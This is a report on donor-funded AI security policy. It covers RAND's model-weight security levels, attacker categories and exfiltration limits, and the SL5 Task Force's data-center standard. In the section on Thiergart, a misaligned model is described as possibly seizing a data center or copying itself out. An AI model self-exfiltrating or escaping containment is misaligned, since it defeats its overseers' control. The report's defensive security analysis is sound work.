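Critics targeted Open Philanthropy before they turned to RAND. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Fortune's (2023) summary of the report, critics saw the fellows as part of a network that was steering Washington toward the long-term risks of AI. Days later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new, well-funded institutes, most of them linked to effective altruism.

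On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop safety standards and required developers of powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) repeated the report and linked it to RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy.

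Around the same time, six members of the House science committee, three from each party, wrote to the head of NIST to ask for a briefing on how it would award its grants. They worried that NIST's new AI Safety Institute would fund outside groups whose research was not open to scrutiny, and they called findings in the AI safety field "often self-referential", according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) presented the letter as a challenge to RAND, but the passages that Nextgov quotes concern the whole field and don't mention RAND.

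Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the most direct attack in a September 2024 letter to Matheny. He wrote that RAND had an "outsized role" in the order, citing Politico's report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts. He also pointed out that the order contained all six policy recommendations from Alstott's September 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee. He cited the $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023 and asked RAND to name everyone who had worked on the order.

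Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the order before Biden signed it, according to Cruz. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two sides therefore disagreed only about how much RAND contributed. RAND maintains that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever pays for it.

Open Philanthropy dates its $10.5 million gift to October 2023, the month Biden signed the order, so only the $5.5 million from April is likely to have paid for much of the drafting. Under the terms of the gifts, Matheny decided how to spend them, which is evidence against the funder having dictated what RAND wrote. But a donor that chooses a leader whose views it knows has little need to give instructions. The match with Alstott's testimony shows at most that RAND influenced the order, not that a donor influenced RAND.

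Cruz also overstated Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies when he called it their "charitable arm". Most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. However, Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, so critics could point to a real financial interest. The Washington Examiner reported that he moved the stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

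Matheny also had a tie to Anthropic. In September 2023 the company made him one of the first five trustees of a body that would eventually choose most of its board, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees had no financial stake in the company. Cruz described Matheny as a current trustee, but *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a statement from Anthropic that he left in December 2023 to prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work. He was still a trustee when Biden signed the order.

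The argument continued after the Biden administration ended. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published documents showing that Matheny, while at the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it, as US law allows. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that such ties don't prove that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

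## RAND's study of how to secure model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's main study of AI security, was published in May 2024 and examines who might steal an AI model and what it would take to stop them. Five of its six authors, Sella Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley, worked at RAND. The sixth, Dan Lahav, worked at Pattern Labs, a security company to which Open Philanthropy had promised $6.8 million three months earlier. The company is now called Irregular, and its web page on the study names Lahav as chief executive. Lahav therefore had a commercial interest in AI developers spending more on security.

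RAND (2024) lists its funding source as "gifts from RAND supporters" and names no donor. Open Philanthropy's gifts are a likely source, because Matheny controlled them and had co-written an interim version of the study in 2023. RAND also thanks Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, among the people who helped with editing, reviewing and strategy. If Open Philanthropy's gifts paid for the study, it is the clearest case of that money going to AI security in the strict sense.

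### How RAND scored the threats

The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and another four had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half therefore had experience inside the companies under discussion, which made them well informed but not disinterested. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo said the work took more than a year and also drew on several hundred written sources.

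The authors first sorted attackers by the resources they could put into a single operation, which they call operational capacity (OC).

| Category | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1, with limited skill | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups; company insiders | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million |
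| OC4 | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, for their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The OC3 figures describe criminal groups. The category also includes disgruntled researchers, who have much less money and skill but start with access to the company's systems. Nevo explained that the two share a category because many of the same defenses work against both, at a similar cost.

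The largest states appear in both of the top categories, OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that they can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful they care about most. The estimate for OC4 seems reasonable, since the Washington Post reported, based on leaked documents, that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Nevo compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special forces.

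*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Fifteen are conventional hacking, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing login details or getting around access controls. Five are specific to AI, such as imitating a model by studying its answers. The other 18 involve eavesdropping and similar channels, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people.

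RAND generally included an attack method only if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system, though not necessarily an AI company's. It also included some new methods, mostly specific to AI, if most of the experts who commented thought them likely to work, and a few advanced methods if several experts testified to real uses that were not public.

Finally, the experts helped score how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker. A score of 1 means at most a 20% chance that a single operation succeeds, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take further attacks. The scores therefore don't give the probability that someone will steal a particular company's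 model.

The experts commented on several rounds of draft scores and debated them in workshops, though most commented on fewer than half of the attacks. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are the authors' interpretation of the group's opinion rather than an average. The authors overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a kind of attacker known to have carried it out.

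Eight attacks got the lowest score for attackers up to OC3 but a higher score for states. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defense against these attacks.

### The five security levels

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the attacker categories by number, so SL3, for example, should stop OC3. RAND first placed each protective measure at the lowest level where the attack it counters becomes feasible, meaning a score above 1, and then adjusted the lists with the experts. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also does everything in SL1 to SL3.

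SL1 is basic good practice. The company stores its weights mainly with a standard cloud provider, requires a second proof of identity at login, records who opens the weights, and installs software updates within a month. RAND advises companies at this level to buy ordinary security products because tools they build themselves are more likely to add weaknesses than to remove them.

At SL2, a company applies the industry's best practices throughout its operations. The weights stay on servers and off laptops, and the company either blocks copies that break its security rules or regularly searches its network for them. Staff log in with physical security keys, outside specialists test the defenses, and the security team sends fake phishing messages to find employees who need more training. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

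At SL3, the company has to assume that an attacker may already be inside. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult, and two people must approve any change to sensitive code. No more than 20 people may make copies. The company also needs two independent layers of security, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. The security team grows to at least two dozen people or 5% of the company, whichever is larger.

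SL4 is the first level designed to stop states. The company keeps the weights on physically separate machines and no longer relies on software alone to protect them. It also uses confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area and releases only the model's answers. SL4 requires four independent layers of security and a security team of about 100, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience with state-level attackers. The team can veto products and changes to the working environment.

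SL5 requires eight independent layers of security. Training and much of the research take place on a network with no connection to the outside world, behind armed guards. Copies that serve customers run inside tamper-proof devices that can answer questions but cannot output the weights. No such device existed in 2024. SL5 is defined more weakly than the other levels. RAND defines systems at SL1 to SL4 as ones that can "likely" stop their attackers, and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

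RAND's defenses from SL3 upward include a limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Because the largest models take up a terabyte or more, such a limit can make theft very slow. As an example for SL3, RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, a researcher would need more than 80 years to steal a one-terabyte model.

However, fifty researchers, which RAND gives as a possible maximum, would need only 20 months between them. A thief may not need the whole file either, since compressed weights still work well. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file, which cuts the time to about eight years for one researcher and two months for all fifty. The allowance therefore protects well against a single dishonest employee but poorly against an attacker who controls many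 accounts. At SL4, hardware limits the total flow from all accounts, for example to 5% of the weights a year.

### Bribery at each level

Bribery shows why protection gets more expensive at each level. RAND gives it the lowest score for OC1 and OC2, a 4 for criminal groups and ordinary state operations, and a 5 for the top operations of leading states. The bribe may not cost much. RAND points out that a spy can pose as someone whose aims the employee shares. An employee who would never help a foreign government might still help a supposed campaigner for openness, so loyalty to the company is not a reliable defense.

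At SL1 and SL2, the company does little about bribery beyond limiting access to relevant staff and keeping records. At SL2, the whole relevant development team can still access the weights. A bribed engineer could copy them, and the records might only help identify the culprit afterward.

At SL3, the company runs background checks on all employees and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights. It trains staff to notice when someone is trying to recruit them and to report odd behavior by colleagues. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information out. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. The company also gives outside testers an employee's login details and has them try to steal the weights the way a bribed employee would.

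SL4 is designed to defend against a patient state, which might bribe two people. Guards and digital checks therefore prevent any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval. Changes to the software around the weights are delayed at least 24 hours so that colleagues can block them. For staff with direct access, RAND recommends vetting comparable to the US military's program for people who handle nuclear weapons. The company also occasionally tests employees' integrity, vets its investors, and tells staff how to report a senior executive to the FBI.

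At SL5, nobody works with the system alone, and executives and staff with sensitive access get bodyguards and counterintelligence support. This is partly because a state that cannot bribe someone may threaten them instead.

Most of the cost of securing model weights comes from not being able to trust any one person. SL2 requires products and training that a company buys once or renews every year. From SL3 upward, sensitive tasks take more people and time, and fewer employees can do them.

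### What companies could do in 2024

In its summary, RAND lists eight urgent recommendations that no leading AI company had fully carried out:

- Write a security plan aimed at preventing the theft of weights.
- Keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems.
- Reduce the number of people with access.
- Make the software that people use to reach the weights resistant to copying.
- Set up a program against insider threats.
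- Build several layers of defense.
- Hire outside experts to imitate real attackers.
- Adopt confidential computing.

RAND estimated that a company could complete most of these within about a year if it made them a priority. Most of the list corresponds to SL3, but confidential computing, which RAND considered the hardest, belongs to SL4. SL3 was therefore roughly within reach for a company willing to accept the inconvenience. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most AI companies at SL2 or SL3.

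No one could yet achieve SL5. RAND thought the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and put in place, probably with help from national security agencies. It recommended starting early on the slowest parts, such as isolated networks and special devices for holding weights. RAND also said it was unclear whether this work would happen unless someone asked for it, which strengthens the case for donors to fund SL5 research.

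RAND left companies and governments to decide which models need which security level. It noted a lively debate about how much security different models need, if any.

### How good the evidence is

The scores and levels are based on expert opinion. RAND reports that the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued only about details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about defending against states, where the stakes are highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

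Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the evidence contradicts two extreme positions he had heard, that standard industry practice is enough and that defense against states is hopeless. States have broken into many organizations that followed standard practice, but they have also failed to obtain some information they wanted. Nevo acknowledged "huge uncertainty" about everything between these extremes. A company deciding whether SL4 is worth its cost faces that uncertainty, so the levels offer the firmest guidance on measures that most security professionals would recommend anyway.

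There are also hardly any recorded thefts of AI models to check the scores against. The two leaks known in 2024 involved Meta's Llama and Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral. Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it openly. Mistral had shared Miqu with customers, and an employee of one of them put it online. Nevo said neither leak was the kind of event the study was about, since neither company had treated the weights as critical to protect.

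The study instead relies on attacks on other targets. Nevo's main example was the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers tampered with a software company's updates, gained a way into 18,000 organizations and chose more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, for closer attention. They went undetected for about 14 months. The case shows that a state can get into well-defended networks through a supplier, but not that the same state could move terabytes of weights out of an AI company undetected.

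RAND argues that public evidence makes the danger look smaller than it is. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND also warns against judging an attack by its market price, because a state that has already built its tools can reuse them for much less. Both points are plausible, but the first makes the estimates hard to test. If nobody reports a theft, the reason could be good security, a lack of interest from attackers, or a theft that went undetected.

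Nobody has tested RAND's lists of security measures as a whole. RAND presents them as the minimum the experts thought necessary, and calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company could adopt every measure in SL4 and still have its weights stolen because it set up one measure badly.

The objection that AI companies feel most directly is that strict security slows research. The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered cheap and very useful and others considered harmful and ineffective.

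Nevo defended strict limits on access with a calculation. If 50 employees can read the weights and each is 98% likely not to steal them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance that someone steals them. The 98% is invented, and the calculation treats each employee's decision as independent, but it shows how small risks add up. Cutting the number to 20 still leaves a one-in-three chance of theft, so reducing access helps but cannot solve the problem alone.

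RAND proposes resolving the conflict by letting people use the weights without being able to read them. Most staff need only a model's output, and researchers who train a model further can do so through limited commands. This should work well for much of a company's business.

It works less well for some safety research. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, gives users full access to the weights and so would fail SL3. Interpretability researchers could still work freely in a sealed room with no outside connection, but RAND accepts that this costs more and is harder to do at scale. Security can therefore hold back alignment research by making the most capable models harder to study, even when it takes no funding from that research. Better tools could reduce this conflict.

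### Use of the levels and later research

RAND intended the levels partly for the safety policies that AI companies were starting to publish. In 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the companies to stronger protection for more dangerous models, but according to RAND, such policies had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. Google DeepMind later adopted the levels by name. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND level for each dangerous ability that a model might acquire. It defines each level by the attackers that the level should stop, rather than by RAND's lists of measures.

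This makes promises easier to compare, since a reader can look up what SL3 is supposed to withstand. Checking whether a company has kept its promise is harder. RAND says that judging which level a real system meets is difficult and even controversial, and a company that adopts only the goal can choose its own measures.

The levels have also spread among people who work on AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, offers an audio version of RAND's short summary, Nevo's *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*. The Security Level 5 Task Force took its name and goal from the highest level.

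In 2026, RAND applied the same approach to the research know-how behind AI models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo and Bradley from the first study, found 44 attack vectors and defined five "insight security levels" using the same five categories of attacker. Philanthropic gifts again helped fund the work, along with RAND's income from operations.

Research know-how is valuable because it reduces the need for computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, roughly every eight months, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. A rival that stole these methods could save years of work, even without stealing a model.

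The two studies differ most on human weaknesses. In 2024, bribery and the other four attacks through people got the lowest score for amateurs and lone professionals. In 2026, experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, probably because an employee can't memorize a terabyte of weights but can unintentionally reveal a useful idea in conversation or a conference talk.

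Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this kind of leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead recommend compartmentalization, dividing the work so that few people know all of it. The first two levels are ordinary good practice, and the third is probably within reach of a normal company. The upper two may require government-style vetting, shielded buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to disrupt research more than strict protection of weights does, because they affect how people talk to each other every day. A company can choose different levels for its weights and its know-how. If it thinks the weights are the more likely target, it could choose SL4 for them and only the second level for its know-how.

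## The Security Level 5 Task Force

In 2024, RAND wasn't sure anyone would begin the slow work needed for SL5. The SL5 Task Force took on that work in March 2025. Its founders wanted to turn RAND's description into a standard specific enough for an AI company to build from.

The task force began inside the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit think tank that brings companies and governments together on problems such as ransomware and communication between nuclear powers. IST's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) credits Coefficient Giving with supporting the launch. As with its gifts to RAND, Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety donor, backed an established institution with government contacts and a much wider agenda.

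In her May 2025 conference talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) described an effort of about 40 people, which she led with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). By the end of the year, IST counted more than 100 participants, many of whom had full-time jobs at AI companies, security firms and data center operators. The core team was much smaller. IST's web page for the project, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, lists six people, including Reiner.

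The team has since become an organization called Security Level 5, with Thiergart as chief executive. Three of its members are mentors at MATS, which describes the organization as an "AI Security Tech Lab" and lists Thiergart's job at IST as a previous one. The name "SL5 Task Force" is still in use.

IST doesn't publish a separate budget for the task force. The whole institute received $9.7 million in 2025, nearly all of it in non-government grants, and spent $5.7 million, including $4.4 million on programs. Those programs also covered school cybersecurity, nuclear risk and several other subjects, so the task force probably cost well under $4.4 million that year. IST also thanks Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and the Future of Life Institute, three funders of work on AI risk, but its list doesn't show which programs they funded. In 2026, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports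 research on emerging technologies, also began funding the task force. Foresight's grant page, *Lisa Thiergart*, doesn't state the amount.

### From alignment to data centers

Thiergart moved into security from alignment research and AI governance. As a MATS fellow in 2023, she worked with researcher Alex Turner on activation steering, a way to change a model's behavior by adjusting its internal signals while it runs. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lisa Thiergart*, she then spent two years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment nonprofits. There she founded a technical governance team, which studied how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement and what tests of AI models fail to show. The team also worked on hardware security, so she had some background in security before joining the task force.

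The evidence that her colleagues also moved from alignment to security is weaker. One founding member, who goes by the name Guy, had analyzed the geometry of language models but had also looked for vulnerabilities in embedded devices, which is ordinary security work. Luis Cosio lists alignment and interpretability among his interests, alongside air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. His profile doesn't show which he worked on first. The evidence therefore documents one prominent person leaving alignment and governance for security, but not a whole team doing so.

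Thiergart presents security as a way to help alignment. Her Foresight Institute page says containing AI systems would "buy time to develop technical alignment solutions". In her 2025 talk, she argued that companies should treat advanced models as a new kind of insider threat, because a misaligned model might try to take control of a data center or copy itself out of it. She didn't think any design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely.

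She also responded to people who doubt that weights are worth guarding if Chinese developers catch up. In a close race, she said, each side has more reason to sabotage the other's training, and a setback of weeks could be decisive once AI systems do most AI research. This is a good reason to protect a model's integrity as well as its secrecy, but it doesn't show that SL5 is the cheapest way to do so.

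### Two tracks and a deadline

The task force has two tracks. The executive track includes decision-makers from AI companies, national security officials, data center operators and chip suppliers, who give direction and point out obstacles. The technical track does the detailed work and has about 100 specialists, including security engineers from AI companies and the government. Its working groups cover machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. Buildings have no working group of their own, although they take up a large part of the finished standard.

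The task force wants companies to prepare now, rather than operate at SL5 now, so that they could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and activate it within six months of deciding to. IST has promised faster activation on its own pages, in one to three months on Thiergart's profile and three to six months on the project page. Six months could plausibly be enough for a company to move its models into a shielded data center it had already built, but not if it first had to find a site.

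The target roughly matches RAND's 2024 estimate that SL5 would take around five years. That may still be too late for the situation the task force worries about most, in which an AI company is close to automating its own research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors autonomously. If that is right, companies could need SL5 as early as 2027. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach SL5 faster.

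### A standard written as an overlay

The task force finished version 0.1 of its standard at the end of 2025 and published it as a preliminary draft in March 2026. The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. A control is a single safeguard, such as requiring two people to approve a sensitive command. Many controls contain blanks for each organization to fill in. An overlay fills in some of these blanks and adds guidance without changing the original text. For example, the catalog has a control for entrances with two interlocking doors, which stop an intruder from slipping in behind an employee. The catalog lets each organization decide where to put these entrances, while the SL5 overlay requires them at every entrance to a protected area.

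Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for this format. Organizations with high security needs already use and trust the catalog, companies that follow it can adopt an overlay more easily, and readers can quickly see what SL5 adds. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also recommends starting from a proven baseline until a standard specific to AI data centers exists. A familiar format reduces paperwork, but most of the cost of SL5 comes from buildings, chips and staff.

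The standard contains 43 controls in ten families. The largest families are protection of systems and communications, with 11 controls, and supply chain risk, with nine. Ten of the 43 controls mostly refer companies to NIST's existing supply chain guidance and add little new material. A complete version would need many more controls. The task force plans to build it on Impact Level 6, which the Defense Department uses for cloud providers that handle secret information. It has also published the *SL5 Control Catalog*, a tool for browsing those requirements.

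The first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and the workforce because these take years to prepare. Companies can often rewrite software in months, but chipmakers have to include security features in a design before manufacturing starts. An SL5 chip, for instance, must keep its memory private even from the computer it is plugged into. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this protection depends on the computer's main processor, and manufacturers of commercial chips generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

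Thiergart and colleagues draw on the rules for rooms where US intelligence staff handle secret material in their requirements for buildings. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with shielding to keep radio signals in. Wireless devices are forbidden, and windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. At least two authorized people must be present at all times.

The staff requirements use five sensitivity levels. Every employee fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for government security clearances, and the company repeats its checks every 13 to 18 months, depending on the level. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort.

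The draft leaves open whether private background checks can ever be good enough against a state, since companies lack the government's records and legal powers. It also questions whether a company's certification of its own buildings means much, although it allows the company's chief security officer to certify them. The draft requires companies to screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt their models, but acknowledges that nobody can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker, so meeting the requirement in full will take a research breakthrough as well as money.

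### Slowing a thief to a trickle

One of the 43 controls, SC-7(10), deals with the theft of weights. NIST's text requires an organization to "prevent the exfiltration of information" (its unauthorized removal) and to test regularly whether it can. An ordinary company might comply by scanning outgoing email. The SL5 guidance instead requires a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, a defense RAND had also proposed.

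To apply the standard, a company first brings together in one building every system that needs direct access to the model's weights, including those for training the model, running it and studying its inner workings. The standard calls this isolated cluster a Weight Enclave. It sits inside a larger company network that is also cut off from the internet.

The company then chooses the limit, for which the draft gives no number. If the model takes up one terabyte and the company assumes, as RAND advises, that a thief needs only a tenth of that, a limit of about 55 megabytes a day would make the theft last at least five years. That is about nine million words of plain text, which is plenty for a small research team but only about 900 words each for 10,000 AI agents working in the enclave. The limit for a ten-terabyte model could be ten times as high.

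Next, the company installs equipment that enforces the limit in hardware, so an attacker who has taken over the servers still can't send data any faster. The theft would take years even if nobody noticed it. This is the main advantage over monitoring, which fails when the attacker avoids detection.

Staff can get more use from the allowance by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results before sending them, or having the model send only an outline of an experiment, which less capable models outside then carry out. The company also watches for data hidden in ordinary output.

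Transfers above the limit have to travel on encrypted drives, so a thief's best option may be to steal a drive or bribe whoever handles it. To prevent this, the standard requires two people for operations on the weights, at least one of them from the highest sensitivity level. The hardware limit removes much of the risk from hacking, but the drives' security still depends on the background checks that the authors aren't sure about.

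### Prototypes, but no known adopters

According to MATS, the task force is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading AI companies and plans a prototype in 2026. The task force hasn't named the companies. MATS fellows who join the project are to visit the data center and test its physical security. Simplify's *Security Level 5*, a job-site profile, puts the mock data center at one to two megawatts, far smaller than the sites where companies train their largest models. The profile isn't very reliable, since it also gives the wrong number of controls for the standard (60).

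No AI company appears to have announced that it has adopted the standard or tested its own systems against it. The best evidence of interest is the list of 19 people in the document's acknowledgments. It includes OpenAI's chief information security officer, two people from Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), and four Anthropic employees, among them its deputy security chief and Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote the 2023 career review for 80,000 Hours. According to the document, being listed doesn't imply agreement with everything in it, but the list does show that people who would have to carry out such a plan helped to write it.

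AI companies are also far from reaching SL5. In 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts them at roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Companies at this stage could adopt parts of the SL5 standard, such as contracts with chipmakers, long before they meet all of it.

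The task force's work has drawn attention from government officials. In July 2026, Thiergart presented the SL5 standard at a NIST workshop on AI data center security (NIST, 2026), and Cosio presented AI705, the task force's adaptation of the intelligence agencies' building rules. The program also included a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI. Inclusion in the program does not imply endorsement, and NIST is also writing its own guidance. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal briefing, reports that NIST released a first draft for public comment that summer. If NIST's version becomes the norm, the SL5 standard could still supply ideas for the strictest cases.

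### What SL5 would cost in speed

AI companies compete on speed, and following the standard in full will slow a company down. Thiergart accepted much of this objection in her 2025 talk. She said that US security clearances take too long for the industry and that splitting up information as strictly as secret government programs do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Many of the industry's key technical staff aren't US citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a remote data center. She replied that companies should adapt government methods where they can and otherwise invent new ones.

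The standard contains several such compromises. Companies run their own background checks, so foreign staff don't need government clearance. An office in San Francisco can join the protected network over encrypted links if it meets the same building rules. Outside the Weight Enclaves, AI models can write and run experimental code in confined environments without full human review. An air gap may hurt AI companies less than most businesses, because they can run their own AI tools behind it. Most importantly, a company can make the preparations now and put off the daily inconvenience until it judges the danger high enough.

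A company still couldn't sell access to its protected model from this network, because the network has no outside connection. RAND's version of SL5 did allow copies of the model to serve customers from inside tamper-proof devices. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, once AI automates research, a model will be worth more for the company's internal work than for sales. That may be true eventually, but a company that still depends on subscriptions to pay for its computers would find the restriction hard to accept. The limit on outgoing data could also rule out training one model across several distant sites, which the authors list as an unsolved problem.

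The restrictions would also affect alignment researchers. RAND thought interpretability researchers could work freely in a sealed room, but the standard would place them inside a Weight Enclave, where it forbids interactive coding. Researchers couldn't run code, look at the result and revise it on the spot, because every program would have to pass testing and receive a digital signature before it ran.

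RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for sites that run trained AI models, supports both sides of the argument. RAND concludes that companies could build such sites today with proven technology. But it recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because fixed software and limited connections make them unsuitable for general use.

How much SL5 would slow research is still unknown. The task force has made this a research question and is looking for MATS fellows to build air-gapped systems and measure how productive researchers are on them.

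## Security research at Washington policy institutes

Open Philanthropy also funded security work at policy institutes other than RAND, including the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan think tank on defense policy; the Institute for Progress (IFP), which promotes faster scientific and technological progress; and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The security work at these three was mostly about AI chips, especially how to keep them out of China. They published much less on protecting model weights.

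### Chips before weights

In January 2024, CNAS and IAPS jointly published *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report on AI chips by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the report calls these controls "lackluster as a stand-alone solution" because controls broad enough to work also hurt American chip companies. It proposes adding "on-chip governance", meaning security features on the chip that help enforce rules about its use. It recommends that the White House set up a group led by NIST to coordinate the policy, and that the Commerce Department reward chipmakers for better security through advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once it exists.

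IAPS followed this with a 2024 report on verifying the location of chips, and worked with CNAS on another about chip smuggling. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which Egan, Michaels and Withers wrote for CNAS in November 2025, was broader and dealt more with AI governance than AI security. It recommended ways for the federal government to detect dangerous AI capabilities and respond to accidents, such as whistleblower protections and joint exercises with AI companies.

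The Institute for Progress (IFP) published the most ambitious proposal for protecting model weights, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written by RAND's Sella Nevo. IFP also proposed a publicly backed research program on hardware that would let a data center prove that nobody had altered or sabotaged the work running on it. IFP's own specialist was Fist, a co-author of the CNAS report, whom Grantable lists as IFP's director of emerging technology policy in 2024.

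IAPS had the most staff assigned to security. In July 2025, it collected its researchers' reactions to a White House plan, and six of those researchers belonged to a Frontier Security team. They commented on secure data centers and the theft of unreleased models, but also on hiring in federal agencies and the testing of military AI, so the team covers more than AI security. At CNAS, Withers and Janet Egan, a former Australian official, worked on AI within a program that also includes biotechnology and quantum computing.

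The same few people wrote much of this research, so the field has fewer specialists than the number of institutes or publications would suggest. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, studied a processor that would sit beside an AI chip and produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done or would do. The British research agency ARIA commissioned that work. Withers later co-wrote *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), which examined tampering during chip manufacture and found that no single countermeasure gives enough protection.

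### Forty million dollars, none of it labeled security

Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it had supported CNAS and RAND to explore "technical approaches to AI security", such as on-chip enforcement and modeling threats to model weights. Presumably CNAS explored the first and RAND the second.

The grant entries mention neither subject. Good Ventures lists the purpose of a July 2022 grant to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) as "artificial intelligence policy and governance" and describes a larger, later grant in the same words. The 2022 grant is the most likely source of money for the chip report, since it covered three years and CNAS published the report halfway through. Open Philanthropy reports that it had previously made two small grants to CNAS, one of $116,744 for work by Paul Scharre on AI and security and one of $101,187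 for a working group on military AI.

Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* and the entries for April 2024 and April 2025 show that the grants to IAPS were for running costs or general support. The first grant came in the same month as the joint chip report, so it is very unlikely to have paid for the research.

Open Philanthropy's grants to IFP are easy to miss because it filed them under innovation policy rather than AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* lists immigration and scientific research as subjects of the first grant, and Open Philanthropy describes the 2023 support similarly.

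| Institute | Date | Amount | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5.1m | 3 years | $1.7m |
| CNAS | Later | $8.3m | 3 years | $2.8m |
| IFP | October 2021 | $2.2m | 1.5 years | $1.5m |
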